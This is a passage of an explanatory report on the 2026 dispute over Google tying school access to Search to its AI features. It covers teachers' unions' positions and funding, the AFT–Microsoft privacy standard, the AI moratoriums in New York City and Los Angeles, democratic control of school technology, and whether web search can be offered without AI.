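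Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are funding the academy with $23 million over five years. *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a World Socialist Web Site article very hostile to the project, gives the breakdown: $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million from OpenAI and $500,000 from Anthropic. All three companies have chatbots that compete with Google's Gemini. Google is not a funder.

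The AFT's executive council endorsed the academy two weeks after the launch. In its resolution, *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, the council mentioned support from technology companies but did not name the companies or state the amounts. It promised that the AFT would remain the academy's "lead educational voice".

### The ten-point plan

Sparks (2026) observed in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* that the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies in 2025, but less than a year later was trying to keep much student AI out of classrooms. Randi Weingarten set out the new position in a ten-point plan on 27 May 2026.

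Two of the points would restrict what students use. Children would not use screens at school until after second grade, when they are about eight, unless there was a compelling reason such as a disability. Elementary schools would have no "student-facing" AI, meaning AI that students use themselves, such as a digital tutor. Older students could use AI only under an educator's supervision, and nobody under 16 could use companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships.

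In three more points about the companies, Weingarten called for a "gold standard" for privacy and safety that suppliers would have to meet, classroom technology research that the industry doesn't pay for, and a tax on large technology companies. The other five points cover active learning, basic skills and civics, students' well-being, school funding, and teachers' intellectual property and academic freedom. She wrote in AFT's *Where We Stand* that she was "not calling for an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire."

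This plan conflicted with Google Search months before the November rule. An AI Overview is student-facing AI, so under the plan a nine-year-old shouldn't see one at school, and a fifteen-year-old should see one only with a teacher supervising. Google gave schools no setting that would achieve this without blocking its search engine. The AFT could therefore object in November without adopting a new principle. Gemini will be off by default, which suits an elementary school that follows the plan, but the school should also leave Google Search off unless Google removes the AI.

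The AFT's convention adopted the plan in July, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). The resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also commits the union to "democratic oversight" of AI and opposes adopting unnecessary, unsafe or untested systems without consultation. Education International's charge that Google undermines democratic decisions is therefore close to AFT policy.

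The AFT's delegates resolved to campaign for banning any technology provider that won't meet the union's standards "from operating in schools or accessing student and educator data". Read literally, this would force Google out of schools if it refused the standards, and schools would lose Classroom and Docs as well as Search. That is hard to reconcile with the AFT's later complaint that Google "bans access to its tools altogether".

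The union also had a stake in the restrictions that Google's rule puts under pressure. In its September press release on the Microsoft agreement, it named Los Angeles and New York City among the school systems that had adopted a framework similar to its own.

### The agreement with Microsoft

The "gold standard" became a contract between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction in September. Weingarten and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) on 7 September. They announced it two days later with Michael Mulgrew, president of the UFT, which didn't sign it.

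Microsoft may not train AI models on what students and teachers type into, upload to or receive from its educational AI products. A narrow exception covers safety and security work, such as detecting a risk of self-harm. Microsoft may collect only the data that a product strictly needs, may not sell it or use it for advertising, and must delete it from its active systems within 180 days of a school's request. It must report a suspected data breach within 72 hours.

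Schools must be able to turn the products on or off according to students' age and grade. Microsoft may not offer features designed to simulate friendship or make students emotionally dependent. It must also pay for an independent study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups of students, and it may not choose the researchers or influence their findings.

The privacy terms leave one sizeable gap. Microsoft can still improve its products using technical data about how people use the tools, if it first removes anything that identifies them. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, pointed out that current AI models can often re-identify people by combining pieces of anonymised information, although nobody has yet tested this on student data.

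A district gets these protections only if it asks Microsoft, which must then write equivalent terms into the district's contract. Sparks reported that the standards would apply to existing contracts from 1 November, but under the text this also depends on a district's request. Once the terms are in its contract, the district can cancel over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or seek damages. The academy and the AFT can expel Microsoft from the standard and say so publicly, after giving it time to put things right, but parents get no comparable power.

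Weingarten called the agreement "iron-clad", which overstates its strength. It lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, although the ban on training AI with data already collected is permanent. The agreement is still more useful to districts than a voluntary pledge, because a district that adopts the terms can enforce them.

Josh Golin of Fairplay gave the unions' deal with Microsoft a mixed review in Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026). He praised the limits on data but thought the unions had avoided the most important question, whether students should use AI products at school at all. His group wants a five-year pause on generative AI in schools. He also thought regulators should enforce such rules, since schools aren't in a position to.

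Mulgrew told Sparks that, even with the agreement, he still supported New York's one-year ban on student use of AI, and that trained teachers should examine the materials before anyone considered lifting the ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't signed when Microsoft did. Weingarten said both had "expressed willingness", according to Fortune (2026). In May she had complained that the companies were slow to accept the standards because they would have to change their products.

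### Would the Microsoft terms solve the problem with Google?

The AFT signed an agreement with Microsoft two months before Google's announcement, and that agreement is the obvious model for the safeguards the union wants from Google. But Google could sign the same text and still keep its rule on Search.

The agreement covers generative AI products "primarily designed and marketed" for students, educators and administrators, and explicitly excludes general-purpose products, including search. It would probably cover Gemini in Classroom, but almost certainly not AI Overviews or AI Mode. Guided Learning in Search is harder to classify, because Google designed it for students but put it inside a general search engine. The exclusion also means that Microsoft has promised the academy nothing about its search engine, Bing.

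Google's new default is stricter than most of what the AFT obtained from Microsoft. Under the agreement, Microsoft must turn off by default only AI features that can take actions for a student outside its own systems, such as sending a message. For other significant new features, it must give notice and let administrators change the settings. Google could argue that its August rollout of Gemini in Classroom met that requirement, since it had announced the change and provided a switch. That argument would be weakest on timing, because Google published its detailed instructions only six days ahead and a checklist at the end of the agreement refers to "required 30-day notices". The agreement's main text, however, sets no number of days.

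Nothing in the ten principles plainly forbids a company from offering an ordinary service only with AI. The closest clause requires that users be able to turn off "memory", the information an AI tool saves about them between sessions, "without losing access to the service". Google's critics want almost the same rule for AI Overviews in Search.

The agreement also has a section headed "No Vendor Lock-In", but it deals mainly with data. Schools must be able to export their files for free and move them to another supplier. That would help a district leaving Google Classroom, but not one that wants to stay with Google and refuse one feature.

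If the AFT's objection to an "all-or-nothing" choice amounts to a request for Search without AI, it is asking Google for something it didn't get from Microsoft. The union could reasonably answer that it negotiated with Microsoft over tools made for education, and that Google created the dispute over Search afterwards. But the AFT would have a stronger case if it asked both companies for the same thing and extended its standard to search engines.

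### The NEA

The NEA's position has changed less. Its delegates adopted a policy statement on AI in July 2024. Education Week reports that such statements are permanent but updated every few years. The statement's first principle is that "students and educators must remain at the center of education." The other four cover ethical development and data protection, equal access, teaching people to understand AI, and evidence that AI improves education.

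The statement on Google's rule is close to a shortened version of this policy, and neither contains anything like the AFT's ban for elementary schools.

The NEA has also helped teachers to start using AI. It runs a series of AI courses with the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), a large provider of teacher training, and it received $325,000 from Microsoft to expand educators' knowledge of AI and let them advise on Microsoft's tools. Cherkin and Champney (2026), who strongly disapprove of both arrangements, describe them in *An Uncomfortable Union*. They add that in 2024 Google promised $10 million for AI training to ISTE and the association it had merged with. The NEA has therefore received money from one of Google's rivals and works with a partner that takes money from Google.

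### Education International

Education International brought more than 200 union leaders, educators and experts to Brussels on 4 and 5 December 2025 for its first global conference on AI. The first question in its account of the event, *Trust cannot be automated* (2025), is "Who controls education?" Participants wanted teachers to have the right to refuse unethical systems, and called for public investment and "resistance to dependency on private platforms".

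One speaker, Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University, described how teachers and parents resisted when South Korea's government introduced AI textbooks from the top down. They objected partly over cost and data protection and partly because nobody had consulted them properly. The federation's concern about consultation therefore applies to governments as well as companies.

The federation's fullest argument is in a paper by Armand Doucet, a Canadian teacher and school vice-principal, which it published in May 2026. Doucet thinks dependence on platforms became part of how schools operate during the pandemic. Schools needed a way to teach remotely and took what was available, so certain suppliers became the default "before any democratic or pedagogical decision had been made". He wants schools to start from a need and ask whether AI is justified for it. He also thinks a skilled teacher can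 use AI well, as an aid to their own judgement.

Doucet calls systems "ambient AI" if they work in the background and shape what people see, sometimes without being asked. AI Overviews fit that description well, and a school can't easily apply a needs-based approach to them when they come with Search.

The federation's members don't all agree on how far to go. At a meeting in Madrid on 29 and 30 June 2026, a representative of one Spanish union federation wanted schools to put AI "on hold" until researchers know how it affects learning. Education International's *Education unions demand a human centred AI* (2026) records that another Spanish union accepted it as a tool to support teachers. Much of the discussion was about regulation and collective bargaining, which make sense only if unions expect some AI to stay. The federation's later warning about a "captive market" follows naturally from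 Brussels and from Doucet's paper.

### Are the unions disinterested critics?

The harshest early criticism of the AFT's funding came from its California branch, the CFT. In a resolution on 4 October 2025, the CFT's governing council said that taking money from technology companies had created a "massive conflict of interest" and undermined members who were trying to keep untested AI out of their classrooms or stop employers from using it to replace staff (CFT, 2025). The council barred its own officers and employees from accepting pay from such companies or attending events they sponsored, and asked the AFT to disclose all its legal and financial partnerships with them. In September, union branches in Los Angeles and San Francisco had already opposed the $23 million.

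A year later the World Socialist Web Site attacked the Microsoft agreement from further left. It complained that the academy had signed with a company that funds it and that the deal didn't cover general-purpose Microsoft products, and both points are correct. It also complained that members hadn't voted on the deal. Convention delegates had told the AFT in July to develop such standards, though they didn't vote on this text. The site exaggerates when it says the strictest prohibitions bind only teachers. The bans on automated grading and discipline are applied through what the academy teaches, but Microsoft itself must not track students' behaviour without a school's written approval.

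Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney, of the parents' movement, compare the academy to courses on nicotine addiction paid for by a tobacco company. They believe AI companies ultimately want to replace teachers. They point out that both unions signed a letter to senators in January 2026 defending "carefully curated" technology in schools. They want the AFT to break with its AI funders, as it did with the Gates Foundation in 2014 after members objected to the foundation's influence on education.

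Weingarten had answered some of this in an email to members on the day the academy opened (AFT, 2025). She acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about technology companies but argued that AI was already in schools and teachers needed to shape its use. She wrote that the Trump administration was hostile to public education, so "no one is going to help us but us." In 2026 she said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training. She also presents the partnership as the union's idea. In a television interview after the Microsoft deal, excerpted in Grabien's *Randi Weingarten Details Agreement with Microsoft*, she said the union had approached Brad Smith because it wanted teachers "in the driver's seat".

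The NEA's president, Becky Pringle, has defended working with companies on similar grounds. Cherkin and Champney quote her as saying that educators and students can't be "passive users" of the technology. Education International apparently didn't object to the AFT's funding either. It published a favourable report, *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025), two weeks after the launch.

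All these critics accused the unions of being too friendly to AI, and they did so before Google announced its rule. Their charge would apply to the November statements only if money from Google's rivals had made the unions too hard on Google, and there is little sign of that. The AFT's plan would tax the union's funders and keep their student products out of elementary schools. Hundreds of Google's own employees also petitioned for Search without AI.

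The unions' most obvious interest here is protecting their members' jobs. In its July resolution, the AFT says it will fight the use of AI to replace workers or weaken unions. Given that policy, it would probably object to Google's rule even without funding from Microsoft. The AFT is not a neutral judge of classroom technology, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The academy's funding is a better reason to be cautious when the AFT praises Microsoft. The academy depends on Microsoft's money, but it is also supposed to decide whether Microsoft has broken its promises and expel the company if it has. The AFT wants research on AI in schools to be free of industry funding because it doesn't trust companies to pay for studies of their own products. The same reasoning applies to an academy that trains teachers to use those products.

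## Who should decide whether students use AI at school?

When Education International says Google's rule "undermines democratic decision-making," it assumes that communities decide democratically what technology their schools use. They do, but mostly indirectly, by electing a school board or a mayor who appoints a superintendent, whose staff choose most of the software. New York City and Los Angeles both restricted students' use of AI in September 2026 without a vote by an elected school board.

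### Who decides now

State law sets the outer limits. Ohio, for example, requires every district to have an AI policy. New York State requires every supplier to sign an agreement about how it will handle students' information, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Pennsylvania's education department advises but does not require schools to find out who controls the data they enter into an AI tool and to assess whether the tool improves students' performance, Education Week (2026) reported. A state could go much further and ban students from using AI at school altogether, as New York has done with phones during the school day.

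Within those limits, a district's elected board usually adopts general policies, approves the budget and votes on large contracts. The superintendent runs the district, and the technology staff decide which services to switch on. Board members may know little about those decisions. In 2024, members of San Diego's board didn't know their district had bought a tool that suggests grades for students' writing, according to LAist's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals*.

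Public bodies have their clearest chance to refuse AI when they vote on contracts. New York's Panel for Educational Policy, which votes on the city's education contracts, turned down an AI product for children in pre-kindergarten to second grade in April 2026, according to *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), a post on the parent activists' blog NYC Public School Parents. But a supplier can add AI to software that a district already has, often at no extra charge, and there may be no new contract to vote on. Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel, wants the city to write limits into its contracts so that companies can't change a product partway through a contract without permission (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*).

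Teachers have limited formal say over whether students use AI at school. Most districts don't have to bargain over which software they use, though a union can often bargain over its effects on teachers' workload or job security. Some states don't allow teachers to bargain collectively at all. Teachers have the most influence in their own classrooms, where they can usually decide whether to use a district-approved tool in a lesson.

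Parents can vote in elections, speak at meetings and organise petitions, but they rarely get to vote on a product. Elections can matter a lot when candidates take positions on AI. Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026) reported that about half of Chicago's school board candidates had signed the pledge for a three-year moratorium by mid-August.

### New York City's moratorium

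On 2 September, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a moratorium on students' use of generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. It applies from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when students are about 14, and covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Students in those grades may not use software that has them work directly with generative AI. The city also bans companion chatbots in every grade.

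High schools can apply to try five AI programs, including one for close reading and another for maths. At most 50,000 students can take part, under a teacher's supervision and for no more than 45 minutes a week. None of the five is a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Every high-school student must also take two 45-minute lessons about AI.

The city made exceptions for assistive technology that students with disabilities need, for students learning English, and for career courses such as computer science. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

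New York's elected mayor controls the school system, so the decision belonged to him and the chancellor. It followed months of public argument. The city's draft guidance, published in the spring, allowed students to use AI for some purposes and received about 6,500 comments, according to Chalkbeat. Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that parents, joined by some teachers and students, delivered a petition with more than 2,200 signatures for a two-year moratorium. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked for an immediate pause, according to ArcaMax.

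Mamdani limited the policy to one year so that the city could judge the results and then extend or amend it. A coalition that includes students, parents, educators and union representatives will make recommendations in April 2027. When a reporter asked why the union wasn't at the announcement, Mamdani replied that Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, had issued a statement of support that morning.

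At the same press conference, a reporter asked what the city would do about products with AI built deeply into them, an important question in the dispute with Google. Ailish Brady, the mayor's adviser on education, said the city would turn the AI off where it could. If it couldn't, the product would be "taken off the board entirely in our schools," according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2026).

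Taken literally, this principle ruled out Google Search with AI, so New York would have had to remove Search from younger students' accounts two months before Google proposed to do so. The city didn't apply it that way. In early November, students still saw AI Overviews in Search, and officials were asking Google to disable them.

### Los Angeles's moratorium

Los Angeles announced its moratorium on the same day, at the first meeting of the school board's committee on AI. It is broader than New York's because it bars all K-12 students from using generative AI on school devices. Teachers and other staff keep their access. PBS News clarified that the Los Angeles ban covers every grade after Ortutay's first reports on Google's rule had described both cities' restrictions as covering only elementary and middle schools.

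Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board* that the restriction affects an estimated 378,000 students. Previously, students aged 13 and older could use AI tools under supervision after completing a lesson on "digital citizenship". The district now blocks websites and apps that its filtering software classifies as AI tools. It can't stop a student from doing homework with AI on a personal device unless the student signs in with a school account.

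In April the board voted 6–0, with one recusal, for limits on screen time, as Sances (2026) reported in *LAUSD Board Delivers Rare Dose of Sanity*. The same resolution called for a report on all the district's contracts for classroom technology, which the board would review. In June the board adopted the detailed screen limits and created the AI committee to recommend a policy, but it set no limits on students' use of AI. The district's staff then imposed the moratorium without a board vote, and the committee's members learned of it at their own meeting.

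Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, told Dale that she was surprised but mostly agreed. She didn't expect the pause to last forever. The committee will give the board its recommendations by the end of the school year, K-12 Dive reported, so the elected members should eventually get their vote.

This makes the contrast between democratic schools and an undemocratic company less clear than Google's critics in the unions suggest. In Los Angeles, the elected school board learned of a major decision on AI at about the same time as the public. None of this makes either moratorium illegitimate, since elected officials in both cities can reverse their staff's decisions and voters can replace the officials.

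### How districts answered Google

Gonez gave the most quoted answer on 13 November, when she called Google's rule a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage." According to Merod, she complained that the two largest districts had taken a stand to protect students and that a supplier was now trying to override them.

But the district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told the committee in November, to applause, that Los Angeles was not bound to Google's products. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," he said. If he is right, "hostage" is a poor description of Los Angeles's position on Search. Gonez could still object to the attempt, and she may have been thinking of smaller districts or of the many other Google products that schools use.

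AI Overviews had disappeared from students' search results by the Monday after the meeting, probably because the district removed them with outside software. PBS News reported that the district had already blocked AI Mode at the start of the school year. Merod reported that the district blocked AI Overviews in September too, but the later date seems more likely because parents noticed the change that weekend.

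The district called the unannounced suspension temporary. Members of Schools Beyond Screens, the parents' group, asked families to send videos of their children's laptops to find out what had happened. Bridie Lee, one of the group's local leaders, was thrilled by the suspension and accused technology companies of trying to impose policy "without anyone's consent". Nobody had asked parents to consent to the district's change either, but they liked it.

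In New York, Mamdani accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools." His officials told Gould that they were contacting Google to discuss the rule and had already disabled the Gemini chatbot and AI Mode on students' Chromebooks.

Smaller districts gave more varied answers. Mongelli (2026), in *Google says schools must use AI or lose search*, asked several on Long Island, east of New York City:

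- Three Village planned to have its technology committee review Google's new terms. The district already removes AI from Google Search with a separate tool and fears that it will lose this ability. Its technology director, Deidre Rubenstrunk, said decisions about AI belonged with the district and education professionals, "not up to Google".
- South Huntington wanted more control for teachers. Its technology director, Marlee Rice, didn't want students to have Gemini "whenever, wherever" once an administrator had enabled it.
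- Oyster Bay-East Norwich was waiting for clear information from Google and direction from the state.

Kenneth Bossert, who leads New York's council of superintendents, said most Long Island districts were cautious and thought schools had to teach students to use AI responsibly. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades, told NPR that Google might have badly damaged schools' trust, but he expected it to listen to feedback. His district, which teaches only high-school students, wants to be an early adopter of AI but objects to the "AI or nothing" approach.

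### The argument from democratic control

None of the three union bodies sets out its argument step by step. Put together from their statements, it goes roughly like this:

1. Public bodies should decide how students are taught, including whether students use AI.
2. By attaching AI to a tool that schools need, Google makes it more costly for public bodies to decide against AI.
3. A supplier that makes a public decision more costly in this way weakens public control over it.
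4. Therefore, Google's rule weakens public control over how students are taught.

#### Should public bodies decide?

Hardly anyone in the dispute rejects the first premise. After the early criticism, Google itself wrote on X that "Schools are in control". Google's strongest point is Gemini's new default, which keeps the tools off while a school board debates the matter. The unions should acknowledge that this is a clear gain for democratic control.

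The premise is hard to apply because a public body represents people who disagree. Google lets an administrator decide whether to turn AI on, and neither teachers who want it nor parents who oppose it get a vote. A board can instruct the administrator, but San Diego's experience suggests that boards don't always know there is a decision to make.

This problem would remain if Google offered Search without AI, since an administrator would still choose between the two versions. It is therefore a weak objection to Google's rule and a better reason for districts to change how they make these decisions. A school board could require a public vote before staff turn on any AI product for students. It could also let teachers choose lesson by lesson, as Rice would like, if the software allowed it. A Google spokesperson told Mongelli that administrators will still be able to set AI features for different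 grades or groups, but that would not let teachers turn the features on or off themselves.

#### Does Google make refusing more costly?

A defender of Google can say that companies are free to choose what they offer. A publisher doesn't have to print a special edition of a textbook for a district that dislikes one chapter. The district decides whether to buy the book, and nobody would say the publisher has undermined democracy.

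This is a good answer to someone who thinks Google owes schools whatever they ask for, but it doesn't refute the second premise, which is about the effect of Google's choice and not its right to make it. The two cases also differ in an important way, because a textbook stays the same after the district buys it, while Google added AI to Search after schools had come to depend on it. Districts therefore couldn't weigh the whole package first. Hasan's proposal for contracts addresses this problem and would work even if Google's current rule disappeared.

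Another reply is that districts can use a different search engine. Kelanic's remark supports Google's case here better than Google's own statements do. If Los Angeles can switch overnight, the rule has made its moratorium only slightly harder to maintain. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for a total ban on AI in the city's schools, told Gould that it would be "incredibly difficult" to disentangle the system from Google. But she was talking about leaving Google entirely, which the rule doesn't require, though PBS News reports that some districts are considering it.

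How hard it is to refuse depends on how good the alternatives are, how much work a small district has to do to set one up, and whether districts such as Three Village can keep removing the AI with their own tools. If Google's change stops those tools from working, these districts will lose an arrangement they have now, and the second premise will be much stronger for them than for a district that never tried to remove the AI.

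#### Does a higher cost weaken public control?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is too broad as it stands. Public bodies face trade-offs all the time, and if every trade-off counted as a loss of democratic control, no school board would ever have had that control. A board that wants smaller classes, for example, has to pay more teachers, but this doesn't undermine its authority.

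The unions need to explain why losing Search is different from other consequences that schools weigh. One possible reason is that Google controls this consequence and has an interest in what schools decide. Suppose a company that repairs school roofs refused to continue unless the district also adopted its reading program. The board could hire another roofer, and its legal powers would be unchanged. Most people would still think the company was interfering in how the district teaches reading, because roof repairs have nothing to do with reading and the company had linked the two to influence the decision.

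Google would say that its case is different because AI is now part of Search. If the company really can't separate them, losing Search for refusing AI is more like having to pay for teachers, an unwelcome condition that comes with what the district wants. If Google could separate them at a reasonable cost but prefers not to, its rule looks more like the roofer's. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who recently co-founded an AI safety advocacy group, takes the second view. He told Gould that this was "a product choice that Google is making", since the rival search engine DuckDuckGo lets people opt in or out of AI.

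The unions could also appeal to Google's size. Google sets one condition for schools across the country, including districts whose voters want very different things, whereas a local roofer who behaved badly would affect only a few districts. Ross, who has promoted educational technology since 1994, worries that advocates like him helped create a system in which one dominant supplier can limit districts' choices. Google's size seems to me the unions' best reason for calling this a question of democracy, since the argument doesn't depend on Google's motive and would apply even to a well-designed product.

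#### Removing a choice and making it costly

"Undermines" could mean that Google's rule takes away a district's choice or that it makes the choice harder. A district can still decide that its students won't use AI, but refusing is harder under the rule, perhaps only slightly in Los Angeles and more elsewhere. Both cities' moratoriums were still in force at the end of November.

Google does not offer schools Search without AI, and it didn't before November either, though this is probably the option many schools would most like. With the rule, Google confirmed that schools won't get it, when many of them were asking for it.

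So the charge is partly right. Whether students use AI at school is still a public decision, but Google's rule puts pressure on it, and Google alone decides how much.

### Was Google answering the two cities?

The timing fits both Gonez's suspicion and Google's own account. Google knew that some districts had restricted AI. When Phillips explained the rule to the *New York Times*, he described what students would see if their school banned AI. This shows that Google understood how the rule would affect these districts, but not that it wanted that effect.

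Google turned Gemini off by default in every school, which supports its claim that it was responding to educators, because a company trying to break the moratoriums would have had little reason to do that. The claim explains less about Google's rule on Search, and Google didn't answer Gould's questions.

Tracy Pizzo, who left Google in 2022 after more than a decade there, suggested a different motive to NPR. Online publishers had sued Google over AI Overviews, and their case depended on treating the summaries and Search as separate products. By her account, the judge regarded them as one integrated product and dismissed the suits. An off switch for schools would be evidence that Google can separate them. Antitrust experts NPR consulted weren't entirely convinced but didn't dismiss the idea, and Google didn't respond to questions about it. If Pizzo is right, Google would have refused schools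 an AI-free Search even without the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles.

The Google employees who petitioned against the rule complained that press coverage made Google look "like we’re punishing schools for not using AI". Even they didn't accuse the company of retaliating, though they may not know why their managers made the decision.

We have better evidence of why Google wants to be in schools. In an internal presentation from November 2020, Google wrote of introducing students to its products, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Rogelberg reported the slide along with Google's reply that such documents "mischaracterized our work." The slide gives some support to critics who say that Google sees students as future customers, but it is six years old and isn't about AI Overviews or the two cities. Nobody has published an internal document showing when Google decided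 on the November rule or whether its managers discussed the moratoriums.

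## Can schools get web search without AI, from Google or anyone else?

Schools can already get web search without AI-written answers, but Google doesn't offer it to them as a supported product. Some districts hide Google's AI Overviews, and a few other search engines let users turn AI off. Google says it has a single version because "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated". That describes the product Google chose to build, but it's weak evidence that Google couldn't build another.

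### How a search engine finds pages

When a student types a question, Google searches an index it has already built rather than the live web. Programs called crawlers fetch web pages and follow the links on them to find more. Google stores what they collect in the index, which, like the one at the back of a book, lists the pages where each word appears.

When a student searches for the causes of the First World War, Google finds matching pages in its index and then ranks them. The ranking depends on many factors, including where the search words appear on a page, how recent the page is, and how many other sites link to it.

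Machine learning has been part of this ranking for more than a decade. In 2015 Google introduced RankBrain, which helps match a search to pages about the same idea even if the pages use different words. In 2019 it added BERT, a language model that accounts for how the words in a search relate to each other. Google's example was a search about whether a Brazilian traveling to the United States needs a visa. Google's older software had largely ignored the word "to" and returned pages for Americans traveling to Brazil.

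RankBrain and BERT count as AI, but they only help choose and rank existing pages. A district that wanted no AI at all would have to give up every major search engine. New York and Los Angeles have restricted only generative AI, which creates new text or images.

### Where the written answers come in

AI Overviews and AI Mode both depend on the older parts of Search. When Google's software predicts that an AI Overview would be useful, it gathers material from relevant pages, sometimes by running several related searches, and a Gemini model writes a summary with links. AI Mode can also split a question into parts, search for each one, write a reply, and answer follow-up questions.

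Google's AI-written answers depend on its search index, which can work without them. Google ran a search engine for about 25 years before adding them. The Associated Press reports that users now get AI answers to "many" searches, which implies that Google still handles others without one.

The difference also affects who is responsible for what a student reads. A link takes a student to a page that somebody else wrote, and the student can ask whether that author is reliable. Google itself produces the text of an AI Overview. A German court ruled in April that Google is legally liable for these summaries because they are its own statements, according to The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”*.

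The line between the two kinds of AI isn't perfectly clear, because Google may use its newer models to improve ranking as well as to write summaries. *Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a reader's comment about a similar problem in Gmail. The commenter complained that users can't turn off Gmail's generative features without also losing older automatic ones, such as inbox sorting, but accepted that Google might now use language models to improve those older features.

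If Google has done the same in Search, removing every generative model might make the list of links worse. But schools only need Google to stop showing students the written answers, whatever models it uses to rank the links.

### Has Google ever left the answers out?

Google's own age limits are the best evidence that it can offer Search without AI. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. In March 2025 it announced that teenagers could use them and that people no longer had to sign in to see them. Until then, Google gave large groups of people, including most of the students in this dispute, Search without AI Overviews, which is very close to the product many schools want.

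It's hard to believe that a feature Google could withhold from teenagers in February 2025 had become impossible to withhold by November 2026, though bringing back the earlier version of Search might take real work. Google could reply that Search changed a lot between those dates. At its 2026 developer conference, it announced that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*.

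Google also introduced a "Web" filter in May 2024. Users who click it after a search get ordinary links without AI Overviews. Google's help pages have recommended it to people who don't want the summaries. A district can partly automate this, because a short code in the address of the results page selects the filter, and administrators can choose the address that Chrome, Google's browser, uses for searches.

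This shows that Google can send a page of links with no written answer. But the filter is a poor control for schools, because a student can return to the normal results with one click. Google could also change or drop the code without telling anyone. And once the new default takes effect, a district will presumably have to turn on Search, AI included, before its students can use the filter.

Some companies buy search results from Google and show them on their own sites. Startpage, a Dutch search engine, has done this for years without showing AI Overviews, so Google can supply its links separately to a business customer. But that arrangement has its own contract and price, and it doesn't give schools a version of Google Search that they can manage with student accounts.

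Google's plans for Guided Learning are more recent evidence. If districts can choose a version of Search that replaces open-ended chat with Guided Learning, as Ross expects, then Google is already building a search engine that recognizes student accounts and changes its AI features for them. Google would only be replacing one AI feature with another. AI Overviews might be harder to remove than the chat, but Google hasn't explained why.

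None of these examples gives schools a setting to turn off AI in Search. The Web filter changes one results page at a time, and Google, not schools, controlled the old age limit.

### How Los Angeles hides AI Overviews

Los Angeles hasn't explained how it removed the summaries, but the Associated Press thought it had probably used another company's software. Fairfax County, a large district in Virginia, has reportedly developed its own plug-ins to remove them.

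Tools like these usually work inside the browser. The administrator installs a program on students' devices, and when Google sends a page of results, the program finds the AI Overview and hides it. Google may still have written the summary and sent it to the device, but the student doesn't see it.

AI Mode is probably easier to block than AI Overviews because it opens as a separate page with its own address, which ordinary filtering software can block. AI Overviews appear on the same page as the links. That would explain why Los Angeles blocked AI Mode at the start of the school year but students saw AI Overviews until November.

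Los Angeles schools have separated AI from Google Search on students' screens, but not in Google's systems. The rest of the page still works, so students can search with Google and get a useful list of links. The headline of TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) slightly overstates this by adding that the schools "did it anyway".

TechSpot also notes that the main weakness of these tools is their dependence on how Google structures its results pages. If Google changes the code around an AI Overview, a tool may stop recognizing it, and students will see the summaries again until somebody updates the tool. Google has not promised to keep its pages compatible. A large district can employ people to watch for this, but a small one may only find out when a teacher complains.

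Google could make these tools unnecessary by adding a setting that turns off the AI. It could also forbid them or make them much harder to maintain, though there is no report that it plans to. A district that turns on Search in 2027 and relies on a plug-in to remove the AI would be taking that risk.

### Google's case for a single version

Google hasn't explained in any detail why it won't offer schools a version of Search without AI. But a spokesman, Davis Thomson, told Education Week in July that its AI search features were "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn". Google presents Guided Learning as its answer to the worry that students will use AI to avoid thinking.

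Google could make a better practical argument. It would have to test a second version of Search separately whenever it changed how results look or work, and it might have to restore older features that AI Overviews have replaced. If schools got an AI-free version, parents and employers would ask for it too, and Google might end up maintaining two search engines for years. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, made a reasonable guess when he told Rogelberg that integrating AI was "surely reducing internal costs".

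TechRadar doubted that a switch to show or hide AI Overviews could be so difficult, and the switch itself probably isn't. But Google would also have to pay to keep the version without AI accurate, secure and useful, and only Google knows how much that would cost.

Google is already preparing special features for student accounts, so it doesn't treat all its users alike, which makes this argument harder to accept. There is also a precedent for a school edition of a search engine. In 2014 Microsoft offered American schools a version of Bing with no ads and with strict filtering of adult content. Removing AI is a different task from removing ads, but Microsoft thought schools were different enough from other customers to justify a separate version.

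Google's argument seems to be about cost and product design, which are legitimate concerns for a company. Google could therefore change its mind, which it couldn't do if the obstacle were technical. Whether the law treats Search and its AI as one product or two is a separate question.

### Other search engines

DuckDuckGo, a smaller American search engine, began offering itself to schools within two days of Google's announcement, according to 650 KENI's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026). It writes some answers with AI and has a chatbot, but users can turn both off. Brave Search, which has its own index, lets users turn off its AI answers too.

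A setting that turns AI off is not enough for a school if students can turn it back on. DuckDuckGo partly solves this with a separate address where its AI features are off. A district could make that address the default and block the main site. Microsoft's Bing would be less useful to a district that wants no AI, because it also puts AI-written answers in its results.

#### Privacy

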